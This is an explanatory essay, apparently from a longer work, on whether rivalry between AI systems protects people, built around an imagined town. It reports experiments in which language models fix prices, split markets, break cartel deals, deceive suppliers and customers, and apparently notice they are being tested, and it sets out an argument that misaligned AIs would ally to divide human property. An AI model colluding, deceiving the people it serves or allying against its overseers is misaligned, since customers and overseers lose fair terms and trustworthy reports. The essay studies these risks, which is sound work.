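When the town sells its reservoir's winter overflow one year at a time, the coral system pays about $3 million a year, because at any lower price the factoring system would buy the water. But the two systems could agree that the factoring system will stay out of the auction. The coral system would then get the water for a token bid and could pay its rival $1.5 million a year in return. It would save $3.5 million a year compared with desalinating, up from $2 million, and the factoring system would get $1.5 million instead of nothing. Together they would gain the $3 million a year that the town would otherwise receive.

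Rivals collude when they keep terms worse for the people they deal with than they would be under competition, by agreement or by tacit habit. No court will enforce a deal between two systems that ignore courts, so it lasts only if each system does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

The same problem arises when the systems sell to the town. A medical consultation costs $20 to supply, and a monopolist would charge $60 and make a profit of $1,600 a day. Suppose n systems all charge $60 and share the customers equally, so each makes $1,600/n a day. A system that charges a cent less takes every customer and makes about $1,600 a day, but only until the others notice and cut their prices to $20. From then on, no system makes a profit.

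If δ is the discount factor from one period to the next, charging $60 forever is worth (1,600/n)/(1 − δ) to each system. Cheating is worth $1,600 once. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

(1,600/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,600, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Extra sellers make collusion harder because each seller's share of the profit shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same.

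The deal over the overflow has the same threshold. If the factoring system secretly outbids the coral system's token bid, it saves $3 million once but gives up $1.5 million a year, so it keeps the deal if its discount factor is at least 0.5. The coral system could break the deal by taking the water and refusing to pay its rival. It would gain $1.5 million this year but lose $1.5 million in every later year, which is worthwhile only if its discount factor is below 0.5.

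The $1,600 cancels out of the condition, so sellers patient enough to hold a price of $60 could equally hold $40 or $25. They could also all charge $20 forever, since none could gain by changing its price alone. As Bichler and colleagues point out, this theory shows which prices can last but doesn't predict which one the sellers will reach.

A period here means the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. If that takes a year and the yearly discount factor is 0.9, at most ten sellers can keep the price high. If it takes a day, the same yearly discount factor is equivalent to about 0.9997 per day, which in principle allows more than 3,000 sellers to keep the price high. AI systems that can change prices within seconds could therefore sustain collusion more easily than human managers do.

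To keep an agreement, the rivals still have to notice when one of them cheats. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out what happens if a rival detects a price cut only with probability ρ. For the two systems in the town, their formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + ρ). That is 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.67 if the chance is one in two, and 0.91 if it is one in ten. Secret discounts help buyers by lowering the price for those who get them and by making the agreement harder to maintain.

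### Dividing up the customers

The systems could also avoid competing by splitting the town along its river. If the factoring system treats only patients on the north bank and the coral system only those on the south bank, each is a monopolist on its own side. Each sells 20 consultations a day at $60 and makes $800, the same as if they had fixed the price together. Cheating is easier to spot than with price fixing, because a single north-bank patient in the coral system's clinic is enough to reveal it. The systems also don't have to agree on a price, so each can raise or lower its own as its costs change.

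They could instead divide up the goods, with one selling electricity and the other medical care. The town would then have only one supplier for each. Such an agreement would be hard to distinguish from ordinary specialisation, in which each system sells whatever it produces more cheaply.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two language models ran firms that sold the same two goods for 50 rounds. The models chose how much of each good to supply, could not communicate, and did not know when the game would end. In all ten reported runs where each firm had lower costs for a different good (40 a unit against its rival's 50), each came to dominate the market for its lower-cost good, often supplying about 80 units while its rival supplied about 5.

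With the demand in that experiment, Cournot competition would have split output about 47 to 27, so the models divided the market much more sharply. But they also produced more in total, and their 85 units gave a price of 57.5, compared with about 63 under Cournot competition. Buyers in those cases therefore paid less, even though they had almost lost their second supplier. The danger for them is that the remaining supplier later cuts its output to the monopoly level of 60 units, which would raise the price to 70.

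Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the test with newer models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with 90 runs under each set of rules. They graded the division of the market from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The average was 3.1 without any rules and 3.0 when the prompt banned collusion. It fell to 1.8 when a program monitored the models' output and imposed warnings, suspensions, and fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit. Such a program could protect the town only if somebody could collect a fine from the factoring system.

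### The argument that AI systems would ally

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* predicts a much broader agreement, in which AI systems divide up everything that humans own. The argument does not require the systems to feel any loyalty to each other. It has four premises:

- Several AI systems of similar strength are hostile to one another, and all want things that humans hold.
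- The systems can talk to one another faster and more often than any of them talks to humans.
- A party that takes part in more of the negotiations has more chances to protect its interests, so the terms gradually come to favour it.
- When humans offer one system a deal against its rival, the rival finds out and makes a better offer.

The essay illustrates this with a story about a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations, old enemies that hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe who knows the land offers to guide one nation to the resources there and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The chosen nation takes the offer seriously. But it meets its enemy many times before it next meets the tribe, and in one of those meetings it tries to score a point by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy.

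The enemy becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the tribe's offer less valuable. Once the plan is known, the enemy can make counter-offers. The two nations have other business to settle, such as a trade treaty, so the enemy has more to offer than the tribe does. In the end the two nations divide the territory between them.

The rival's offer could beat the tribe's. Suppose, for example, that the factoring system and the coral system are about to split a $100 million valley equally. The town offers to help the coral system take the whole valley for $20 million, leaving the coral system with $80 million. The factoring system would rather keep a little than lose everything, so it offers the coral system $85 million and keeps $15 million. The town can then lower its price to $10 million, and the factoring system can raise its offer to $95 million.

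The town and the factoring system are now competing to offer the coral system better terms. The coral system gains from this rivalry, and the town ends up with little or nothing. Speed matters because whoever makes the last offer wins, and the factoring system can make many offers in the time the council takes to arrange a meeting.

The story is only an illustration, and the history of North America fits only part of it. The European powers agreed not to bid against each other for Native land, but they fought over it despite their frequent contact.

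More frequent talks help rivals find a deal, but don't make them keep it. In the example, the factoring system has to trust that the coral system won't take the last $5 million as well. The essay suggests that advanced AI systems could solve this problem by jointly building a new system whose goals are a weighted mix of their own, and giving it all their resources. Each could check the design before handing anything over. Humans could not join, because they wouldn't know how to check whether the new system shared their values. The essay concedes that each builder might try to sabotage the project in its own favour, but notes that people make treaties despite similar temptations.

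### Systems that care a little about people

The first commenter on the essay objects that some AI systems would be partly aligned with humans and would naturally form a coalition because they share some concern for humanity. The commenter expects fully misaligned systems, which share nothing, to ally only out of necessity, and compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

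The essay assumes that neither system near the town cares about people at all. Suppose instead that the coral system counts each dollar the town loses as a loss of w dollars to itself. The deal over the overflow gains the coral system $1.5 million a year and costs the town $3 million, so the system would refuse it only if w were more than 0.5, meaning that it cared more than half as much about the town as about its reefs.

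Even much less concern for people could be enough to protect the town from something worse. Suppose the two systems consider clearing the valley of people. Each system would gain $5 million a year, and the townspeople would lose the $70 million a year they live on. The coral system refuses if w is more than about 0.07. A system that cares slightly about people may therefore object to destroying them but still agree to give them very poor terms.

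The coral system's refusal also has to affect the outcome. If the factoring system can clear the valley alone, the coral system must be willing and able to stop it. In that case, the coral system's concern for people and its strength together protect the town, since a rival that only wanted the water would not have intervened.

### Whether cheating would break the alliance

Another reply is that each member of a cartel gains by cheating, so the alliance should fall apart. This is right when the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n fails, so impatient systems will cheat, and so will patient ones if there are many of them. Patient systems will also cheat if they can hide what they do.

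The condition assumes that the systems compete for the same town repeatedly. A plan to seize the reservoir and divide it happens only once, so a system that took more than its share couldn't be punished with the loss of future sales there. It could instead be punished with the loss of other business between the systems. Suppose cheating over the reservoir would gain the coral system $50 million, but the factoring system would respond by ending business elsewhere that is worth $10 million a year to the coral system. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost business is worth $10 million × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $90 million, so the coral system keeps to the plan.

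The more the AI systems trade with one another, the easier it is for them to keep an agreement that harms the town. The town can threaten to end only its own trade with them, which may be worth much less to them than their trade with one another.

### Experiments with language models as sellers

Researchers have tested whether AI sellers reach such agreements. They told today's language models to seek profit and had them sell to simulated buyers who could pay. The results are evidence about how AI sellers would treat customers with money, but they can't show whether a system that wants a reservoir for its own purposes would bid for it or join with other systems to take it.

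Bichler and colleagues found that standard learning programs mostly brought prices down to cost. They also put language models into the same market, where a unit cost 0.10 to supply, buyers would pay up to 0.36, and the cheapest seller got all the customers. In one set-up, the model was given its own and its rival's prices over the last 100 periods and set a new price every period. In another, it was given a summary of its own sales and profits, and every 25 or 50 periods it set the probability of charging each price. A program then drew the prices using those probabilities.

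Buyers kept 15 percent of the available surplus when two models used the first set-up, and 95 percent when they used the second. Both set-ups used the same underlying model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered, using a market with differentiated products and running each version five times. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the rise above the competitive price. The models' notes fit this finding. In the first set-up, 94 percent mentioned things like avoiding a price war or restoring a high price, compared with 34 percent in the set-up where the model updated every 25 periods.

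But hiding prices does not always protect buyers. In one run, a model that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The two sellers' prices rose and fell together, and over the last 100 periods buyers paid 0.26 on average, far above cost. Adding sellers did not reliably help buyers either. Three models with full price histories ended at an average of 0.26, and four ended at 0.36, the most that buyers would pay. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these markets only once, however.

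Another test supports the reply that cheating pays. Bichler and colleagues had a language model compete against a learning program that kept its price slightly below the model's high one. The program took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the model stopped charging the high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested the effects of patience and the number of sellers more systematically. They used an open model made by DeepSeek and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. Each unit cost $1 to supply. Two sellers would charge about $1.47 if they competed and $1.92 if they maximised their joint profit.

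Two patient models, told to use a discount factor of 0.95, settled at $1.80, while two impatient ones, told to consider only the current round, settled at $1.47. A patient model facing an impatient one ended at $1.62. When one of two patient models could not see its rival's past prices, the average price was about $1.58. These results follow the theory quite closely, since both patience and the ability to detect cheating raised prices.

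The effect of extra sellers is harder to interpret because Keppo and colleagues measure every price against the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price in their demand formula falls as more sellers enter. The last two columns of the table apply that formula to each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price with that many sellers | Above that price |
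|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three would have charged. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but they still charged about 15 percent more than five competing sellers would. They were patient enough to sustain a higher price, so they probably had trouble finding one that all five would accept.

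Differences between sellers sometimes weakened collusion. When a language model was paired with an older kind of learning program, prices were only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level, because the program did not respond to the model's attempts to keep prices steady. But a large and a small version of the DeepSeek model settled at about $1.78, almost as high as the price two equal versions reached, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Rival AI systems may therefore be able to collude even if one is considerably more capable.

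Keppo and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the price that would have maximised their joint profit. When the prompt included an instruction to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, close to cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found the opposite for a written ban, so the effect of such instructions seems to vary with the model and the market. In any case, the factoring system has no owner who could instruct it to compete.

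Sellers that choose quantities can also collude. In Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, GPT-4 agents decided how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. Over nine runs with two firms, average prices ranged from 110 percent to more than 180 percent of the Cournot price, which is already above cost. The same model produced the Cournot quantity against a program that always did so, which suggests that it could compete but behaved differently against another copy of itself.

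Deshpande and Jacobson also ran a market with five firms of unequal size three times. Prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Cournot level. The four larger firms held back production, while the smallest, with 5 percent of the market, produced more than its Cournot quantity and more than doubled its profit in some cases. The extra output barely changed the price, so the larger firms tolerated it and buyers hardly benefited. A small firm can therefore cheat on a cartel and profit without breaking it up.

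When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with programs that chose the most profitable response to the last round's output, the price returned almost to the Cournot level. A few large sellers that refuse to collude may therefore be enough to keep the others from holding prices up, but someone has to ensure that those sellers refuse.

### Price-fixing between vending machines

In these experiments the models could only watch one another's behaviour. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate vending machines in the same place for a simulated year. These models can also email, trade with and pay one another.

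In July 2026, the company matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 against each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that each model used a human name. The models knew the others were AI systems but not which ones. They could complain to a management address, but their complaints never led to any action.

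All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. A TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026) calls this a stab in the back. Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report Sol because it considered the trick competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

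Cheating was profitable here, but it saved buyers only one cent a bottle. At $2.14 the sellers still made 64 cents on each sale, almost as much as the cartel had planned. A broken agreement helps buyers substantially only if the sellers keep undercutting each other instead of just matching the new price.

Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus's competition result as $11,182, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as its average from five solo runs. Vending Times also reports that Opus broke 11 agreements during the competition, Sol two and Kimi one.

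In other runs, collusion varied by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. In five games described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 noted that its plan was technically collusion but went ahead with it.

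By September the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in four games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three newer models still deceived their suppliers. They finished with an average of about $26,500, compared with roughly $17,600 for the July group. Because the models were different, this does not prove that competing on price earned more than colluding, but there is no sign that the cartels were very profitable for the July models.

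The market was much the same in both months, so the change probably came from how companies trained their models. That is encouraging for people who deal with well-trained AI systems, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from a system whose training failed. The models may also behave better because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, running a machine in the solo version, recognised that it was in a simulation. It recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes.

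### What the council could do about collusion

The town can make an agreement between its bidders harder to keep by auctioning the overflow with sealed bids. The factoring system could then win a year's water for slightly more than the token bid, which gives it a reason to break the agreement. In an open auction, it would gain nothing by cheating, because the coral system would see its bid and could answer at once.

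The council could also hold auctions less often. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the discount factor between auctions is 0.9 if the council sells the water every year, but 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if it sells a ten-year permit. Two bidders need a factor of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement, so they could do it with yearly auctions but not with ten-year permits. However, the town would lose its yearly chance to punish misconduct by refusing to renew the permit.

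Longer permits are less effective at preventing agreements between very patient systems. If the yearly discount factor is 0.99, the discount factor over ten years is about 0.90, and two bidders can easily keep to their agreement.

A minimum price would help even then. If the council refuses to sell a year's overflow for less than $2.5 million, the coral system would still rather buy it than desalinate for $5 million. The town would receive $2.5 million a year even if the factoring system never bid. The council would need a good estimate of what desalination costs the coral system, and it would have to be willing to let the water run into the sea for a year or two if the coral system waits for a lower price.

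## Whether human customers could judge the offers

Even if the rivals never agree on terms, competition improves only the parts of an offer that customers can compare. When the two AI systems compete on price for the town's medical consultations, they charge $20, which just covers the computing power, and the townspeople gain $3,200 a day. Suppose the $20 pays for a careful diagnosis, a hasty one costs $5, and patients can't tell them apart. A hasty diagnosis misses more diseases, so it is worth $30 less to each patient.

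If the factoring system switches to hasty diagnoses and charges $19, it wins every patient and makes $14 on each. The coral system has to do the same to win them back, and the price falls to $5. Patients who still believe the diagnoses are careful now buy 95 consultations a day. Their own valuations of the consultations would imply a consumer surplus of about $4,513, but each of them has lost $30 without knowing it, so the true figure is about $1,663.

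Patients who realise that the diagnoses are hasty do a little better. They buy 65 a day and gain about $2,113. They would rather pay $20 for careful diagnoses, but neither system can sell them because patients wouldn't believe that they were careful.

### Goods that the buyer can never check

A shopper can inspect a chair before buying it and judge a restaurant meal after eating it, but a driver who pays for new brakes may never learn whether the old ones were worn out. Economists call the brake repair a credence good, because the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gives medical, legal and financial services as examples. The seller knows what the buyer needs and can do too little, do too much, or charge for work it never did.

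Advice from an AI system far more capable than any person is usually a credence good too. Suppose the factoring system tells the council that the reservoir's dam will fail unless the town spends $8 million on it. The town pays and the dam holds, but it would also have held if the repair had been unnecessary. The council couldn't work out for itself whether the dam needed the repair, so it can't check the system's answer either.

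Some advice is easier to check than to produce. Customers can test the combination of a safe by trying it, and they can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain within a day. Competition could work well for advice like this. It is much less likely to work for advice about rare disasters, distant consequences, or what would have happened if the customers had chosen differently.

### How misaligned advisers could serve a user well

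Collina and colleagues give the best theoretical reason to think competition could still help. In their model, a user has to choose an action, and several AI systems have information that the user lacks. Each system has its own preferences about what the user does, and can influence the choice only by talking to the user.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems made by rival drug companies. Each system's goal is for patients to get better, but also for the doctor to prescribe its maker's drug. The table gives invented scores for one patient, with each system adding 4 points for its maker's drug.

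| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's health, which is all the doctor cares about | 8 | 5 |
| Score for the system made by A's maker | 12 | 5 |
| Score for the system made by B's maker | 8 | 9 |
| Average of the two systems' scores | 10 | 7 |

One of the systems scores the worse drug higher. But the average of the systems' scores is always the patient's health plus 2, so ranking the drugs by that average gives the same order as the doctor's ranking. The biases cancel out because each drug has a single maker and every maker has a system in the market.

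The general condition uses scores from 0 to 1. Let u be the user's score for an outcome and Uᵢ the score that system i gives it. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every possible outcome

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest error that remains with the best choice of weights. The condition is that the user's interests lie in or near the convex hull of the systems' scores, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

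The proof concerns equilibria, situations in which no system would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose the doctor is prescribing drug B to the patient in the table. If either system switched to honest advice, the doctor would prescribe drug A. A's maker would then gain 7 points and B's maker would lose 1, an average gain of 3, which is also the doctor's gain. When the average gain is positive, at least one system must gain, so that system would switch. Prescribing drug B therefore can't be an equilibrium.

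Collina and colleagues prove three theorems of this kind:

- If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium among the misaligned systems the user loses at most 2ε compared with having the aligned one.
- If the user simply reports honest beliefs during the conversation and usually, though not always, picks the best-looking action, the user still does nearly as well as possible. This requires the user's knowledge and the systems' knowledge to overlap, so that having one makes the other less valuable.
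- If the user tests all the systems and then consults only the best one, the user again loses at most 2ε, with no conditions on who knows what.

The theorem about honest beliefs is weaker than it sounds. For a choice between two actions, its formula gives a worst case of about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to reduce the error in the user's estimates to 0.1, allowing a one-in-ten chance that the conversation fails. Real conversations might succeed much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

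Consulting advisers with opposite biases isn't enough either. In another of their examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The two lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer calls half of the guilty defendants innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 points, compared with 2 under full information. The judge gets 2 only if each lawyer takes account of what the other will reveal.

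### How often the condition holds

The condition might hold because developers are all trying to align their systems with the user and make different mistakes. If the mistakes are independent and average to zero, a large enough group of systems will satisfy the condition. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world and an ε of 0.1, about 415 systems give a 95 percent chance of satisfying it. With only three or four systems in the market, the condition would hold only by luck or if their biases happened to cancel, like those of the drug companies. Systems trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes, and adding more of these systems would not remove them.

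The experiments were more encouraging. Collina and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and used its scores in place of a user's. They gave the same model 100 reworded versions of the instructions to represent imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted mix of the versions' scores had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. On films, where the target was the average rating by real people, the reduction was about 71 percent, but a plain average of all the versions did worse than the best single one.

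They also compared how nine language models and individual Americans answered opinion polls. A weighted mix of the models again came closer to people's answers than any single model did. But these tests measured average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error among the outcomes that matter. A mix that fits 999 moral scenarios closely and gets one very wrong would do well in the experiment but could still mislead the user.

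In another test, Collina and colleagues calculated the equilibria of small games with up to six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guaranteed, and adding a second system usually improved the user's result significantly. When the condition failed, competition did not always help.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

In the model, AI systems fix their behaviour before the conversation starts. This fairly describes a company that releases a finished AI system, but Collina and colleagues accept that it will fit less well as AI agents remember more and change over time. For example, the factoring system could give the town excellent advice for ten years and then lie about the decision that matters most to it.

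The user also has to know how each system behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it says. Assuming this sets aside much of the problem with credence goods. Suppose the council tests a system on 100 old questions whose answers it already knows. A system that lies on one question in 1,000, chosen at random, has a 90 percent chance of passing, and one that lies only when nobody can check the answer will always pass.

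The model also assumes that the user is the one who acts. A biased system can get its way only by influencing the user's decision, so a rival can stop it by telling the user the truth. If the factoring system can drain the reservoir without the council, a warning from the coral system will help only if the council can act on it.

Finally, the systems must not share an interest that conflicts with the user's. Suppose the council asks both whether AI systems should be allowed to own land. Both would gain from a yes, so every weighted average of their scores is biased towards yes, and neither has a reason to explain the risks. Because scores run from 0 to 1, the guarantee provides no assurance once ε reaches 0.5.

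Systems that compete fiercely over everything else can also share an interest in withholding information. Suppose some of the doctor's patients would do best with rest, which scores 9 but makes no company any money. If the doctor doesn't know this, half of these patients get drug A and half get drug B, and either drug scores 8. With the 4-point bonus for its maker's drug, each AI system averages 10 points per patient if neither mentions rest, but only 9 if the doctor learns that rest is best.

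In a single round, neither system would keep quiet, because each could raise its average to 10.5 by recommending rest only to patients who would otherwise get its rival's drug. But if the systems advise the doctor year after year, they can sustain their silence as sellers sustain a high price. A discount factor of one-third is enough in this example.

### Training models to win over an audience

The theorems are about advisers that want to influence what the user does. Sellers and political candidates also want to influence people's choices, and dishonesty can help them get chosen. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

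For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning behind it. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct before and after training.

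El and Zou's headline figures are:

- a 6.3 percent increase in sales, with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing;
- a 4.9 percent gain in votes, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric;
- a 7.5 percent rise in social media engagement, with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

Each gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. The table uses one model for each task, always trained with text feedback, and shows how common the misconduct was.

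| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misconduct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |

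About three more sales pitches in every 1,000 were deceptive. One described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is much more serious. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the reported figure was 78.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that the silicone was made up. A pitch that named a material probably sounded more informative, and the training rewarded whatever the customers liked. The models had been instructed to stay truthful.

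Competition didn't always have this effect. After training with text feedback, Llama won 52.4 percent of social media contests, while the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. When El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 88. They note that real people, unlike their simulated audience, can look things up and punish invented claims. That ability would help with a watch case, but much less with advice that nobody can check.

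### Language models selling expert services

Erlei and Meub tested what happens when buyers do find out whether a service worked. They set up markets in which GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and cured only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

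In markets that lasted a single round, most customers stayed away. Those markets worked reliably when a rule forced experts to solve the customer's problem. Over 16 rounds, competition brought prices down and most customers joined in, but the experts kept cheating. Experts given no special instructions gave the cheap treatment to at least 87 percent of the customers with big problems who came to them. Customers could see afterwards that they hadn't been cured, yet they kept coming back if the price was low enough.

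Erlei and Meub report that customers usually earned more than experts, but their customer figures include the 1.6 that a customer could have had by staying out of the market. The table shows each side's surplus per round, after subtracting the 1.6 from customers' earnings, in the 16-round markets where no rule limited what experts could do or charge.

| What the experts' instructions told them to pursue | Could customers recognise experts they had used before? | Surplus per expert | Surplus per customer |
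|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | No | 2.04 | 0.01 |
| Nothing in particular | Yes | 2.17 | 1.27 |
| Their own payoff | No | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Their own payoff | Yes | 1.57 | −0.73 |
| Fairness | No | −0.01 | 3.95 |
| Fairness | Yes | 0.93 | 2.82 |
| The total payoff | No | −0.82 | 4.63 |
| The total payoff | Yes | −1.06 | 4.82 |

Experts took most of the surplus unless their instructions told them to care about the customer. Being able to recognise an expert helped customers in some markets and hurt them in others. The experts' goals therefore mattered far more than competition or reputation, so a town would probably fare badly if none of its suppliers cared about it.

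The customers also judged offers by price and overlooked whether the prices gave experts a reason to cheat. In some single-round markets, experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Experts told to pursue their own payoff charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. They made 3 on either, so they had no reason to choose the wrong one, but customers stayed away. Experts without special instructions charged about 4 and 7, which earned them 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one. The lower prices attracted every customer, and the experts cheated them.

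### Shopping through an assistant

A person who can't judge an offer could ask an AI assistant to do it, but sellers can learn to exploit the assistant's weaknesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping platform with six sellers. A formula stood in for the assistant and gave a product's place in the list much more weight than its quality and price. Affonso based the formula partly on tests of older models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which chose a product from the top half of the list 77 percent of the time.

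The platform learned to rank and label products, and the sellers learned how to write descriptions and how much to bid for a good position. When both learned at once, consumer surplus fell by 37.1 percent compared with a market that ranked products by quality and had honest descriptions. It fell by 27.0 percent when only the platform learned. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 percent, because the platform still ranked by quality and better sellers could afford to promote themselves more.

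The platform and the sellers didn't communicate, so this differed from price-fixing between rivals. The platform's income rose modestly, the sellers' profits fell, and much of the buyers' loss benefited no one. When buyers overruled half of the assistant's choices, they still lost 15.1 percent of their surplus.

In Affonso's simulation, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together was 19.7 percentage points. Replacing the assistant with one that considered only quality and price reduced this to 0.7 without adding sellers. An assistant used by millions of people makes the same mistake for all of them, so sellers have a strong reason to find it.

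Assistants did much better in a simulated car rental market. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had language models play renters, assistants and six rental firms. The firms charged a daily rate plus two fees in the small print. Renters could avoid one by refuelling the car and the other by cancelling an optional extra online before a deadline.

Renters without assistants read the terms on more than 80 percent of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. That rose to 97 percent with an assistant that could cancel for them, and to 93 percent with one that could only give advice and reminders. Real people hardly ever read the small print, so they might gain more than these renters did from having someone read it for them, and less from reminders.

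When the firms didn't react, renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day. Once firms raised their daily rates to recover some of the lost fees, the saving fell to $8.70, so the firms took back about a third of the gain. About $5.00 of the remaining saving came from lower bills and $3.70 from assistants making sure that renters got a car at all. Renters without assistants paid about 40 cents a day more on average, too little to distinguish from no change.

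The assistants succeeded because the fees were written down. Even a capable assistant can't learn whether a dam needs $8 million of repairs just by reading a contract.

### What the town's own assistant would need

The town's assistant would need permission to act, and sellers would have to let it. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, a firm could cut the assistants' success rate to 13 percent by accepting cancellations only by telephone. The factoring system could likewise refuse to deal with the town's assistant. The council would then need the coral system as an alternative, or some other way to make the factoring system worse off for refusing.

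An assistant could deter lies without catching all of them. Suppose the coral system could gain $3 million by giving the town bad advice, but would lose future business worth $9 million if the town found out. The system does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is above one in three. An assistant that raised this chance from 10 to 40 percent would be enough to deter it, even though most bad advice would still go undetected. If the system could gain $10 million by lying, even certain discovery would not deter it.

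False alarms would weaken this protection. If the assistant also condemned good advice 20 percent of the time, honesty would raise the coral system's chance of keeping the town's business by only 20 percentage points, worth $1.8 million. The system would gain more by lying, which would earn it $3 million.

The hardest requirement to meet is loyalty, because the council can't easily check its assistant's advice either and has to trust the assistant for some other reason. An assistant supplied by the factoring system, or paid by sellers for each purchase, would be a poor choice. If people could build an assistant that was both loyal and as capable as the two systems, they would already have an aligned AI that capable and would depend much less on the rivalry.

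A loyal but weaker assistant could still be useful if it got the rivals to check each other. It could show the factoring system's report on the dam to the coral system and ask it to find mistakes. Collina and colleagues compare their work to debate, a similar proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The assistant would then only have to follow the argument, not find the mistake itself.

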